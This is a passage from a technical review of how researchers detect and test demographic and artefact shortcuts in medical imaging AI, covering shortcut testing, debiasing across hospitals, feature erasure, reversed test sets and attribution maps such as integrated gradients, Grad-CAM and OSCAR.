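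Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) devised a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They varied how much a model encoded a demographic attribute and checked whether the fairness gap changed with it.

Their network has a shared part that turns an X-ray into features, and two "heads" that predict disease and age from those features. During training, corrections from both heads adjust the shared part. The researchers multiply the age head's corrections by a number they choose. A positive number makes the features carry more information about age, a negative number makes age harder to predict from them, and zero gives an ordinary disease model.

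They trained 125 models on each dataset, using 25 values of this number and five random starting points for each. They then froze every model and trained a probe to predict age. On X-rays from the NIH collection, the probe's average error was 11.9 years for the ordinary effusion model, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time.

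The researchers also measured how much each model's true and false positive rates changed with patients' age. If models that encode less age information are consistently fairer, age encoding is contributing to the unfairness.

To check that the test worked, the researchers strengthened or weakened the link between age and effusion by leaving some patients out of the training data. In the table, a negative correlation means that models with a larger error in predicting age were fairer, which is the sign of a shortcut.

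| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |

The test worked as intended. The experiment also shows that a probe alone reveals little about whether a model uses the information it encodes. Among models that encoded age about equally well (the probe could predict it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and by 47% when they were biased.

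Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race, using models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original, so the original did not need the racial information to perform well. These results are some of the better evidence that a chest X-ray model can use race as a shortcut.

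A skin disease model gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But changing the age encoding had no significant effect on fairness, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the disparity. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have included too few of them.

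It seems safer to call the acne result inconclusive. Its correlation of −0.18 (p = 0.07) was close to the −0.22 that the researchers counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data.

The test shows whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but not how much harm the shortcut does. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, and users of the test must judge how much improvement is considerable. This definition lets the researchers study attributes such as age, which can be a legitimate clue to disease.

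### Encoding and fairness gaps in thousands of models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect "no finding", pleural effusion, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They then probed the models for age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race, and compared the results with the gaps between groups in missed disease.

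Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between demographic groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

A correlation across models is too weak to confirm that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts, although the paper says it does. The models differed in their training settings, and a setting could affect both how much demographic information a model encodes and how unequal its errors are. Brown and colleagues changed the encoding deliberately, so their results make a causal link more plausible, but they also found that equally strong encoding can occur with very different gaps between groups.

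Yang and colleagues also tested several debiasing methods, which change the training to make a model fairer. ReSample rebalances the groups in the training data. GroupDRO concentrates the training on whichever group the model currently does worst on. DANN and CDANN are adversarial methods, in which a second network is trained to predict the demographic attribute from the model's features, and the model is penalised when that network succeeds. CDANN does this separately for patients with and without the disease.

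Debiasing worked well on new patients from the same hospital. With ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The debiasing methods GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts this trade-off.

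### Why fairness at one hospital may not carry over

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays, from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but models that were fairer in Boston were not always fairer elsewhere. For effusion, models with smaller gaps between age groups in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

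A simple equation shows how this happens:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in Group 1's error rate − change in Group 2's error rate

Debiasing reduces the gap at the hospital where a model was trained, but the gap will return if moving the model to a new hospital affects one group more than the other. For example, a model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost no gap between women and men at its own hospital. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

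Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and how ill those patients are, and any of these differences can affect some groups more than others. Suppose young patients at one hospital tend to have early disease, which is hard to see, and debiasing makes the model more likely to flag them, so that it misses 20% of disease in both young and old patients. At a hospital where young patients have more advanced disease, the model will still apply the same correction, and so will miss less disease in the young than in the old.

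Developers often can't test a model at every hospital that might buy it, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose one using only the original hospital's data. Among models that were accurate enough, the one that encoded the demographic attribute least had, on average, smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN, which tries to remove the attribute, was the best debiasing method by this standard.

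This advice is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest, because the test probably counted random resamples as independent results, as in the CheXzero audit. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton describes the adversarial models as only slightly fairer on new patients. Only one of the outside datasets, CheXpert, recorded race, so the evidence on whether racial fairness carries over from one hospital to another comes from a single pair of hospitals.

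Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told Trafton that hospitals should evaluate any outside model on their own data, and train their own model if they have enough data. Without that evaluation, a hospital has little reason to rely on a developer's claim that a model is fair.

### Erasing an attribute from a model's features

Researchers can also remove an attribute from a finished network's features and see what happens to the diagnoses. A common method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the features as little as possible while preventing a linear probe from using them to predict the attribute. For features h with average μ and covariance Σ, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as:

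r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, then rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction (the plus sign marks a generalised inverse). P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ. The formula then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original features. For an attribute with two groups, this removes at most one direction.

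After erasure, the group means m₁ and m₀ are equal, so w · (m₁ − m₀) is zero for any disease weights w. A linear disease score therefore has the same average in both groups, even if one group really is more ill.

Erasing group information can create unfairness where there was none. Suppose a feature is 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one, and that 30% of Group A and 20% of Group B are ill. The feature's averages are then 0.30 and 0.20, or 0.25 overall if the groups are the same size. *LEACE* (2023) describes a variant for cases where each patient's group is known, which subtracts the group's average and adds the overall one. An ill patient then scores 0.95 in Group A and 1.05 in Group B, although both scored 1 before the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global erasure from task-conditional erasure, which works within each diagnosis and would not change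 this feature.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly against removing all demographic information. If a model's features have the same distribution in every group, its predictions do too, a condition called demographic parity. The model must then make mistakes when prevalence differs between groups. The paper cites a proof that the two groups' error rates must total at least the difference in prevalence, which would be 10 percentage points for Groups A and B.

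Erasing a demographic attribute from a model can help researchers test whether the model uses it, even when erasure does not fix the model's bias well. If the model's errors change after the erasure, it was using either the attribute or something correlated with it.

### What happened when researchers erased age, race and sex

Askari and Golnari (2026) tried this in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, using a sample of 15,000 CheXpert patients. They took features from two large pretrained networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, used LEACE to erase age, race and sex together, and trained small disease classifiers on the features before and after erasure. The table shows how well probes could still predict sex, and how much higher, in percentage points, each group's underdiagnosis rate was than that of its comparison group (patients aged 60 to 80, or white patients).

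| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for sex, linear probe | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| AUROC for sex, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Extra underdiagnosis, under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Extra underdiagnosis, 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Extra underdiagnosis, Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

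The gaps for younger patients shrank with both networks, while AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. With BiomedCLIP, however, the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from 2.7 points below the comparison group's to 3.5 points above it. The change in the racial gap was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

These results show that the original classifiers used information related to age, but not that this was a mistake. Younger patients in CheXpert are more likely to be healthy, and erasing age may also remove real signs of disease. The confidence intervals come from only three training runs, and Askari and Golnari call them crude.

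The erasure was also incomplete. A nonlinear probe could still identify sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's features, and the disease classifiers in the table were nonlinear too, so they could have used the remaining information about sex. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which traces of bias remained after this kind of debiasing.

A larger study seems to show the opposite. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained networks on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 patient characteristics, including 20 illnesses, they removed the part of the features that could be predicted linearly from that characteristic, retrained a linear classifier, and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings.

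| Characteristic | AUROC for reading it from the features | Average loss of AUROC for findings after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the three characteristics to read, but it mattered least. How closely a characteristic was associated with the finding in the patients' records mattered more than how easily it could be read, and explained about half of the variation in the loss.

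Removing race only reduced the racial gap in AUROC from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation together made the classifiers less accurate but did not narrow the gaps between age groups or sexes.

The two studies may disagree about age because they measured different gaps. Suppose a model uses age to add 0.1 to every young patient's "no finding" score. More young patients who are ill will then cross the threshold and be counted as healthy. But the ranking of young patients by score will not change, so the AUROC among them will stay the same. Erasing age could therefore narrow the underdiagnosis gap, which Askari and Golnari measured, without affecting the AUROC gap, which Kim and colleagues measured.

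The small drop in AUROC after removing race does not rule out a harmful shortcut. Race is a weak predictor of most findings, so removing it can leave a classifier's overall ranking almost unchanged, even if the classifier had been using race to shift one group's scores.

### Reversing the link between sex and disease

Another approach is to change the test patients rather than the model. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) selected CheXpert training images so that a patient's sex predicted whether they had pleural effusion 95% of the time. They then tested the models on the original test images, on a balanced set in which sex and effusion were unrelated, and on a set in which the link was reversed. A model that relies on sex should do badly on the reversed set.

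The study compared an ordinary model with several remedies. Rebalancing shows the model the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often. Feature disentanglement splits the model's internal numbers, or features, into one set for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them, using a measure such as distance correlation or mutual information. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the disease features, where 50% is chance.

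| Method | AUROC, original | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, reversed | Sex identified from disease features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
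| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The ordinary model looks mediocre but usable on the original test images. It does slightly worse than guessing on the reversed set, which makes its reliance on sex obvious.

The rebalanced model's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 on the reversed set, about as little as with the best disentanglement methods, although sex could still be predicted correctly from its disease features two-thirds of the time. The adversarially trained model's features contained about as much information about sex, but its AUROC fell to 0.64. Two models can therefore encode an attribute about equally well and rely on it to very different degrees.

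Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works best across their datasets. On these chest X-rays, however, rebalancing alone did nearly as well, and it trained in about 2 minutes, compared with 52 for the version based on mutual information.

The planted link was much stronger than most demographic differences in hospital data, so an ordinary chest X-ray model would probably rely on sex much less. Links this strong do occur when developers combine data from different sources. Müller and Berens describe a widely used COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. They warn that a model may switch to another shortcut once developers remove the first.

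### Choosing a test

The tests differ in how much access they need to the model, and in what a result can establish.

| Test | What it needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | The model's internal features | The attribute is available to the model | The probe may be too simple to find it |
| Multitask training | The training data and the ability to retrain | The attribute helps to predict the disease | A shortcut may add too little accuracy to notice |
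| Shortcut testing | The training data and enough computing power to train many models | This way of training produces unfairness that depends on the encoding | There may be too few models or patients to detect the effect |
| Erasure | The internal features and a new final classifier | The classifier used the attribute or something correlated with it | Nonlinear information may remain |
| Reversed test set | The model's scores and enough patients who break the usual pattern | The model's ranking depends on the attribute or something correlated with it | A weak shortcut may cause too small a drop |

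All of them also need reliable records of patients' diagnoses and demographic attributes.

A hospital that buys a model often sees only its scores, so the reversed test set is the only practical option in the table. This test set can be hard to build for small groups, because reversing a pattern means discarding many of the patients who fit it. Only 4% of the MIMIC-CXR scans that Glocker and colleagues used, for example, came from Asian patients.

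## Attribution maps on medical images

An attribution map requires only the model and one image, whereas tests for reliance on a demographic attribute require patient records. The map colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the output, so a shortcut such as a hospital tag might show up as a red patch. Researchers have found real shortcuts this way, but when they plant shortcuts to test the maps, the results are mixed. Race and sex are also harder to see on a map than a tag is.

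### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the input gradient. For each pixel, it measures how much the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a model that has a single input:

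f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A gradient-based attribution map can miss a feature that the model relies on. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if a hospital tag in an image has pushed a network's predicted probability of a diagnosis close to 1, the gradient at the tag may be almost zero.

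Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image. The software fades the image in from the baseline, calculates the gradient at each step, and averages the results:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the model's score, i is the pixel, and α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the pixels' attributions add up to the model's score for the image minus its score for the baseline.

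The result depends on the baseline. A pixel as dark as the baseline gets a score of zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero. Air looks nearly black on an X-ray, so with a black baseline, the air around a collapsed lung would get almost no credit even if the model used it for the diagnosis.

Other reasonable rules can divide the credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a rule based on Shapley values gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective." They proved that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the kind of method and the path from the baseline in advance.

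Grad-CAM, the method that most of the medical studies use, works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. This layer contains many feature maps, which are small grids showing where in the image the network has detected a certain pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate a weight for each feature map A^k, by averaging the gradient of the score y over its Z cells:

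w_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

They then add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k)

In the networks used, the method produces a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the map is blurry. The method also sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only evidence for a finding. If a model lowers its disease score when it detects that a patient is a woman, the signs of her sex will not appear on the map for that disease.

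### What a bright region means

A bright region on a Grad-CAM map means that patterns that raise the model's score are active around there. On an integrated gradients map, it means that those pixels account for much of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Neither map shows which property of the region matters. If the bottom of a lung lights up, the model may have detected fluid, the shadow of breast tissue, or the exposure of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the same problem with a photograph of a cat, where the map easily locates the animal but does not show why the network calls it a tiger cat.

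A dark region may still have influenced the output, for example by lowering the score or by repeating information found elsewhere in the image.

It is also hard to check whether a map is right. If it highlights something absurd, either the model has learned to rely on that feature or the map is wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues could find no test on ordinary images that distinguishes the two. Researchers can instead change the highlighted feature and watch the model's output, or plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what the map should highlight.

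### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, and their 112,120 negative images came from one US hospital. The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

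The researchers then made attribution maps. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should. But the maps also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which had a different style in the two sources. To test whether the letters affected predictions, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

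DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

Grad-CAM's low resolution can hide small artefacts. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are medically relevant. Finer gradient maps of the same network also highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The paper describes these only as possible shortcuts, which is appropriate because it reports no experiment that removed them.

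The heart MRI study, *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, altered its images to check what the maps suggested about networks that predict race. The scans came from 218 Black and 218 white people, matched by age and sex. The brightest spot on the Grad-CAM map was in the heart in 6% of test images, elsewhere in the body in 42%, and on an image artefact in 50%. Blurring the heart lowered the networks' accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but cropping the image tightly around the heart lowered it to 55%, close to chance.

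The maps had therefore highlighted the right part of the image, but this shows only where the information about race is, not whether a medical model uses it. The researchers were mainly interested in models that outline the heart, which can be less accurate for one race than another. Training those models on cropped images reduced the racial gap in accuracy but did not remove it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

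These successes do not show how many shortcuts the maps miss. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by bone age, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

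The researchers calculated a "spurious score" to confirm that a model had learned the shortcut. Suppose a model assigns 100 hand X-rays to classes other than "before puberty", and 90 of them switch to "before puberty" when the researchers add the tag. Its spurious score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.10 for every artefact.

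They then made maps with four methods. Besides the input gradient and integrated gradients, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation to make the map look cleaner. They compared maps with a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Three comparisons matter:

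- **Known signal:** the relying model's map of a tagged image, compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score means that the method finds a shortcut the user already suspects.
- **Cause for concern:** the relying model's map of an untagged image, compared with the normal model's map of the same image. A high score means that nothing on the map would alert a user who has no tagged images.
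- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, compared with the relying model's map or with the ideal map. A high score means that the method blames the tag even when the model ignores it.

The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm (relying model's map) | False alarm (ideal map) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
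| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they marked it only somewhat less clearly when the model did not. With the input gradient, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the relying model and 0.56 for the normal one. On the dog photographs, it was 0.71 for the relying model and 0.76 for the normal one, so the map marked the tag more clearly when the model ignored it. A user who sees a bright tag on one of these maps therefore learns little about whether the model uses it.

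The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, yet by their own scale, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked quite different. However, maps can also differ between two sound models that started training from different random weights, and someone with only one map from one model could not recognise the difference as a warning. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

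The study also tested TCAV, a method that works with concepts instead of pixels. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures whether moving the model's internal features towards that concept raises the score for a class. When the researchers tested for the spurious signals, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, they could not tell the models that relied on spurious signals from the normal ones, so TCAV also depends on the user suspecting the right signal.

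Finally, 200 people judged models that recognise dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

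| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Relying model, no warning | Relying model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results rejected the faulty model. The maps helped somewhat, since even without a warning, people who saw them rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital needs more than mild doubt to reject a model that appears accurate.

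*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reported an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. The researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The maps marked the background, but users still did not convincingly reject the model.

### Experiments with better results

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps. They tested the known-signal measure on simple images of shapes, where a perfect map scored 1.000 and a map of random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the kind of image.

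Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted artefact (a square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on the maps of 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from the maps of the other 60 models which ones relied on the artefact. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98% on another, compared with 50% for guessing.

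It did almost as well on the second set when the image lacked the artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. People could see no obvious difference between these maps, so the maps contain information about shortcuts that users miss.

That doesn't help much with a shortcut nobody suspects, although the paper claims to address this case. The classifier had been trained on maps from dozens of models that relied on the same artefact, and a hospital that could train such models would already know which artefact to look for. The images were also much simpler than X-rays.

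In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in real chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They added an artefact to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. The artefact was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines, or a dark area covering part of the lower image. The same proportion of positive test images contained the artefact, so the AUROC rose as the models relied on it more, and reached almost 1 when every positive image had it.

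Researchers compared explanation tools by calculating what share of an artefact's pixels was among the 10% of pixels that each tool scored highest. A random map would score about 0.10. They used only images for which adding or removing the artefact changed the model's answer, so they knew that the artefact mattered.

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model had learned the shortcut. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' results, where it was best at marking a known tag but also gave the most false alarms. SHAP was the best tool for an ordinary network. It hides patches of the image in different combinations and measures how the output changes. It worked extremely well for the tag but poorly for the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues suggest that the tag was small enough for a single patch to cover.

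Attri-Net, a network designed to be easier to interpret, had the most consistent results. It produces a map for each disease and then calculates the diagnosis from that map with a simple formula, so the map is part of the model rather than an explanation added afterwards. A follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), reports that the model's overall map for an enlarged heart captured 75% of the pixels in a planted tag. When the researchers trained the model to avoid the tag, that share fell to 0.2%.

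These results show that the choice of tool matters, but they do not contradict the finding about unknown shortcuts. Sun and colleagues knew where the artefact was and measured how well the map covered it. They did not test whether someone without this knowledge would notice the problem, and they list such tests as future work.

### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

The false alarms may have a simple cause. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of a set of photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another, it was on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks.

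The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar photographs but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both.

The maps barely reflected this difference. All five methods tested, including integrated gradients, gave the watermark area about twice as much importance per pixel as the image as a whole, whichever data the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

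The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. Accuracy stayed about the same, but with some methods the watermark got less importance than before instead of more. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why this could happen with that method, since it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so pixels with high numbers tend to get high scores.

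Clark and colleagues ignored whether importance was positive or negative, and a map that kept the sign might separate the networks better. They also did not test Grad-CAM or medical images. But the markers on an X-ray are bright letters with sharp edges, which these methods tend to highlight, so DeGrave and colleagues' maps might have highlighted the letters even if the networks had ignored them. Their conclusion is convincing because they swapped the letters and the predictions changed.

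### Signals that people cannot see

Demographic shortcuts are harder to identify than tags. Someone who sees a highlighted letter knows it is not a sign of disease. Nobody knows what race looks like on a chest X-ray, so a viewer cannot recognise it even if the map highlights the right pixels. Researchers also cannot cut race out of one X-ray and paste it into another, as they did with the letters.

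A demographic shortcut can also change a diagnosis while barely changing the map. Suppose a network gives a patient a score of 0.52 for pleural effusion because it detects fluid, then subtracts 0.05 because it detects that she is Black. Her final score of 0.47 falls below the threshold of 0.50, so the model misses her illness. If the signs of race are spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, integrated gradients gives each pixel about −0.000001 for race. If the fluid covers 2,000 pixels, each of those gets 0.00026 for fluid, about 260 times the magnitude. The map would look like a correct detection of fluid. Grad-CAM would not show the subtraction either, because it discards negative evidence.

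Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, looked for demographic shortcuts in models that read brain MRI scans. They trained the models to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which the diagnosis was linked to sex or race, then tested them on data with the opposite pattern. Accuracy generally fell for the combinations that were rare in training, which suggests the models had learned a shortcut. The researchers found no clear pattern in the Grad-CAM maps that would have revealed it.

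To compare the maps statistically, they then divided the brain into regions and ranked these by average importance in three networks: the biased disease model, a baseline disease model without the added bias, and a model that predicts sex or race. They calculated how far each region's rank in the biased model differed from its rank in the baseline, did the same for the model that predicts sex or race, and measured the correlation between the two sets of differences. With one type of network, ResNet50, the correlation was 0.85 and 0.59 in two experiments on sex and 0.32 in one on race.

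These figures look more impressive than they are, because both sets of differences subtract the same baseline. Let T, S and B be the rankings from the biased, attribute and baseline models. If they are unrelated and vary equally, with variance v, then:

correlation of (T − B) and (S − B) = v/(2v) = 0.5

A correlation of 0.59 is close to what three unrelated rankings would produce, and 0.32 is below that. The researchers also ran a test that allowed for the shared baseline, and only the 0.85 passed among the three ResNet50 results. With a second type of network, the correlations were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08. The 0.66 and the 0.08 passed, although a pass is hard to interpret for a correlation so close to zero. The evidence that the maps can reveal a race shortcut is therefore weak, partly because the dataset included only 85 Black people.

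A later method called OSCAR deals with the baseline better. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, calculate a partial correlation, which measures how similar the rankings of the biased model and the attribute model are once the baseline's ranking has been taken into account:

r(T, S given B) = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

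Three unrelated rankings now give a result of about zero. On CheXpert images in which sex predicted pleural effusion 99.5% of the time, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. As the researchers added more patients who broke this pattern, the correlation fell towards zero, and the lowest accuracy among the combinations of sex and diagnosis rose. A probe would have missed this change, since with ResNet50 its AUROC for sex was 0.92 in the most biased model and 0.91 in the balanced one.

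OSCAR can therefore detect a strong demographic shortcut that people cannot see on individual maps. Its significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat neighbouring regions of a blurry map as independent. OSCAR needs each patient's sex, enough data to train a balanced model, and aligned images. Someone with all this could also detect the shortcut by comparing error rates on a balanced test set, so OSCAR's main advantage is showing where the shortcut is.

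That information was much more useful for photographs of faces than for chest X-rays. The researchers also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using data in which nearly all the blond people were women. OSCAR traced the shortcut to regions such as the lower part of the face. Reducing the influence of those regions raised the ResNet50 model's accuracy for the worst-off group from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, the regions linked to sex were spread across much of the image, perhaps partly because of shadows from breast tissue. The same correction raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and lowered it from 35% to 33% with another network. Fluid around the lung also varies in position, so reducing the influence of a region can remove signs of disease along with signs of sex.

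## Feature scores and interpretable models for patient records

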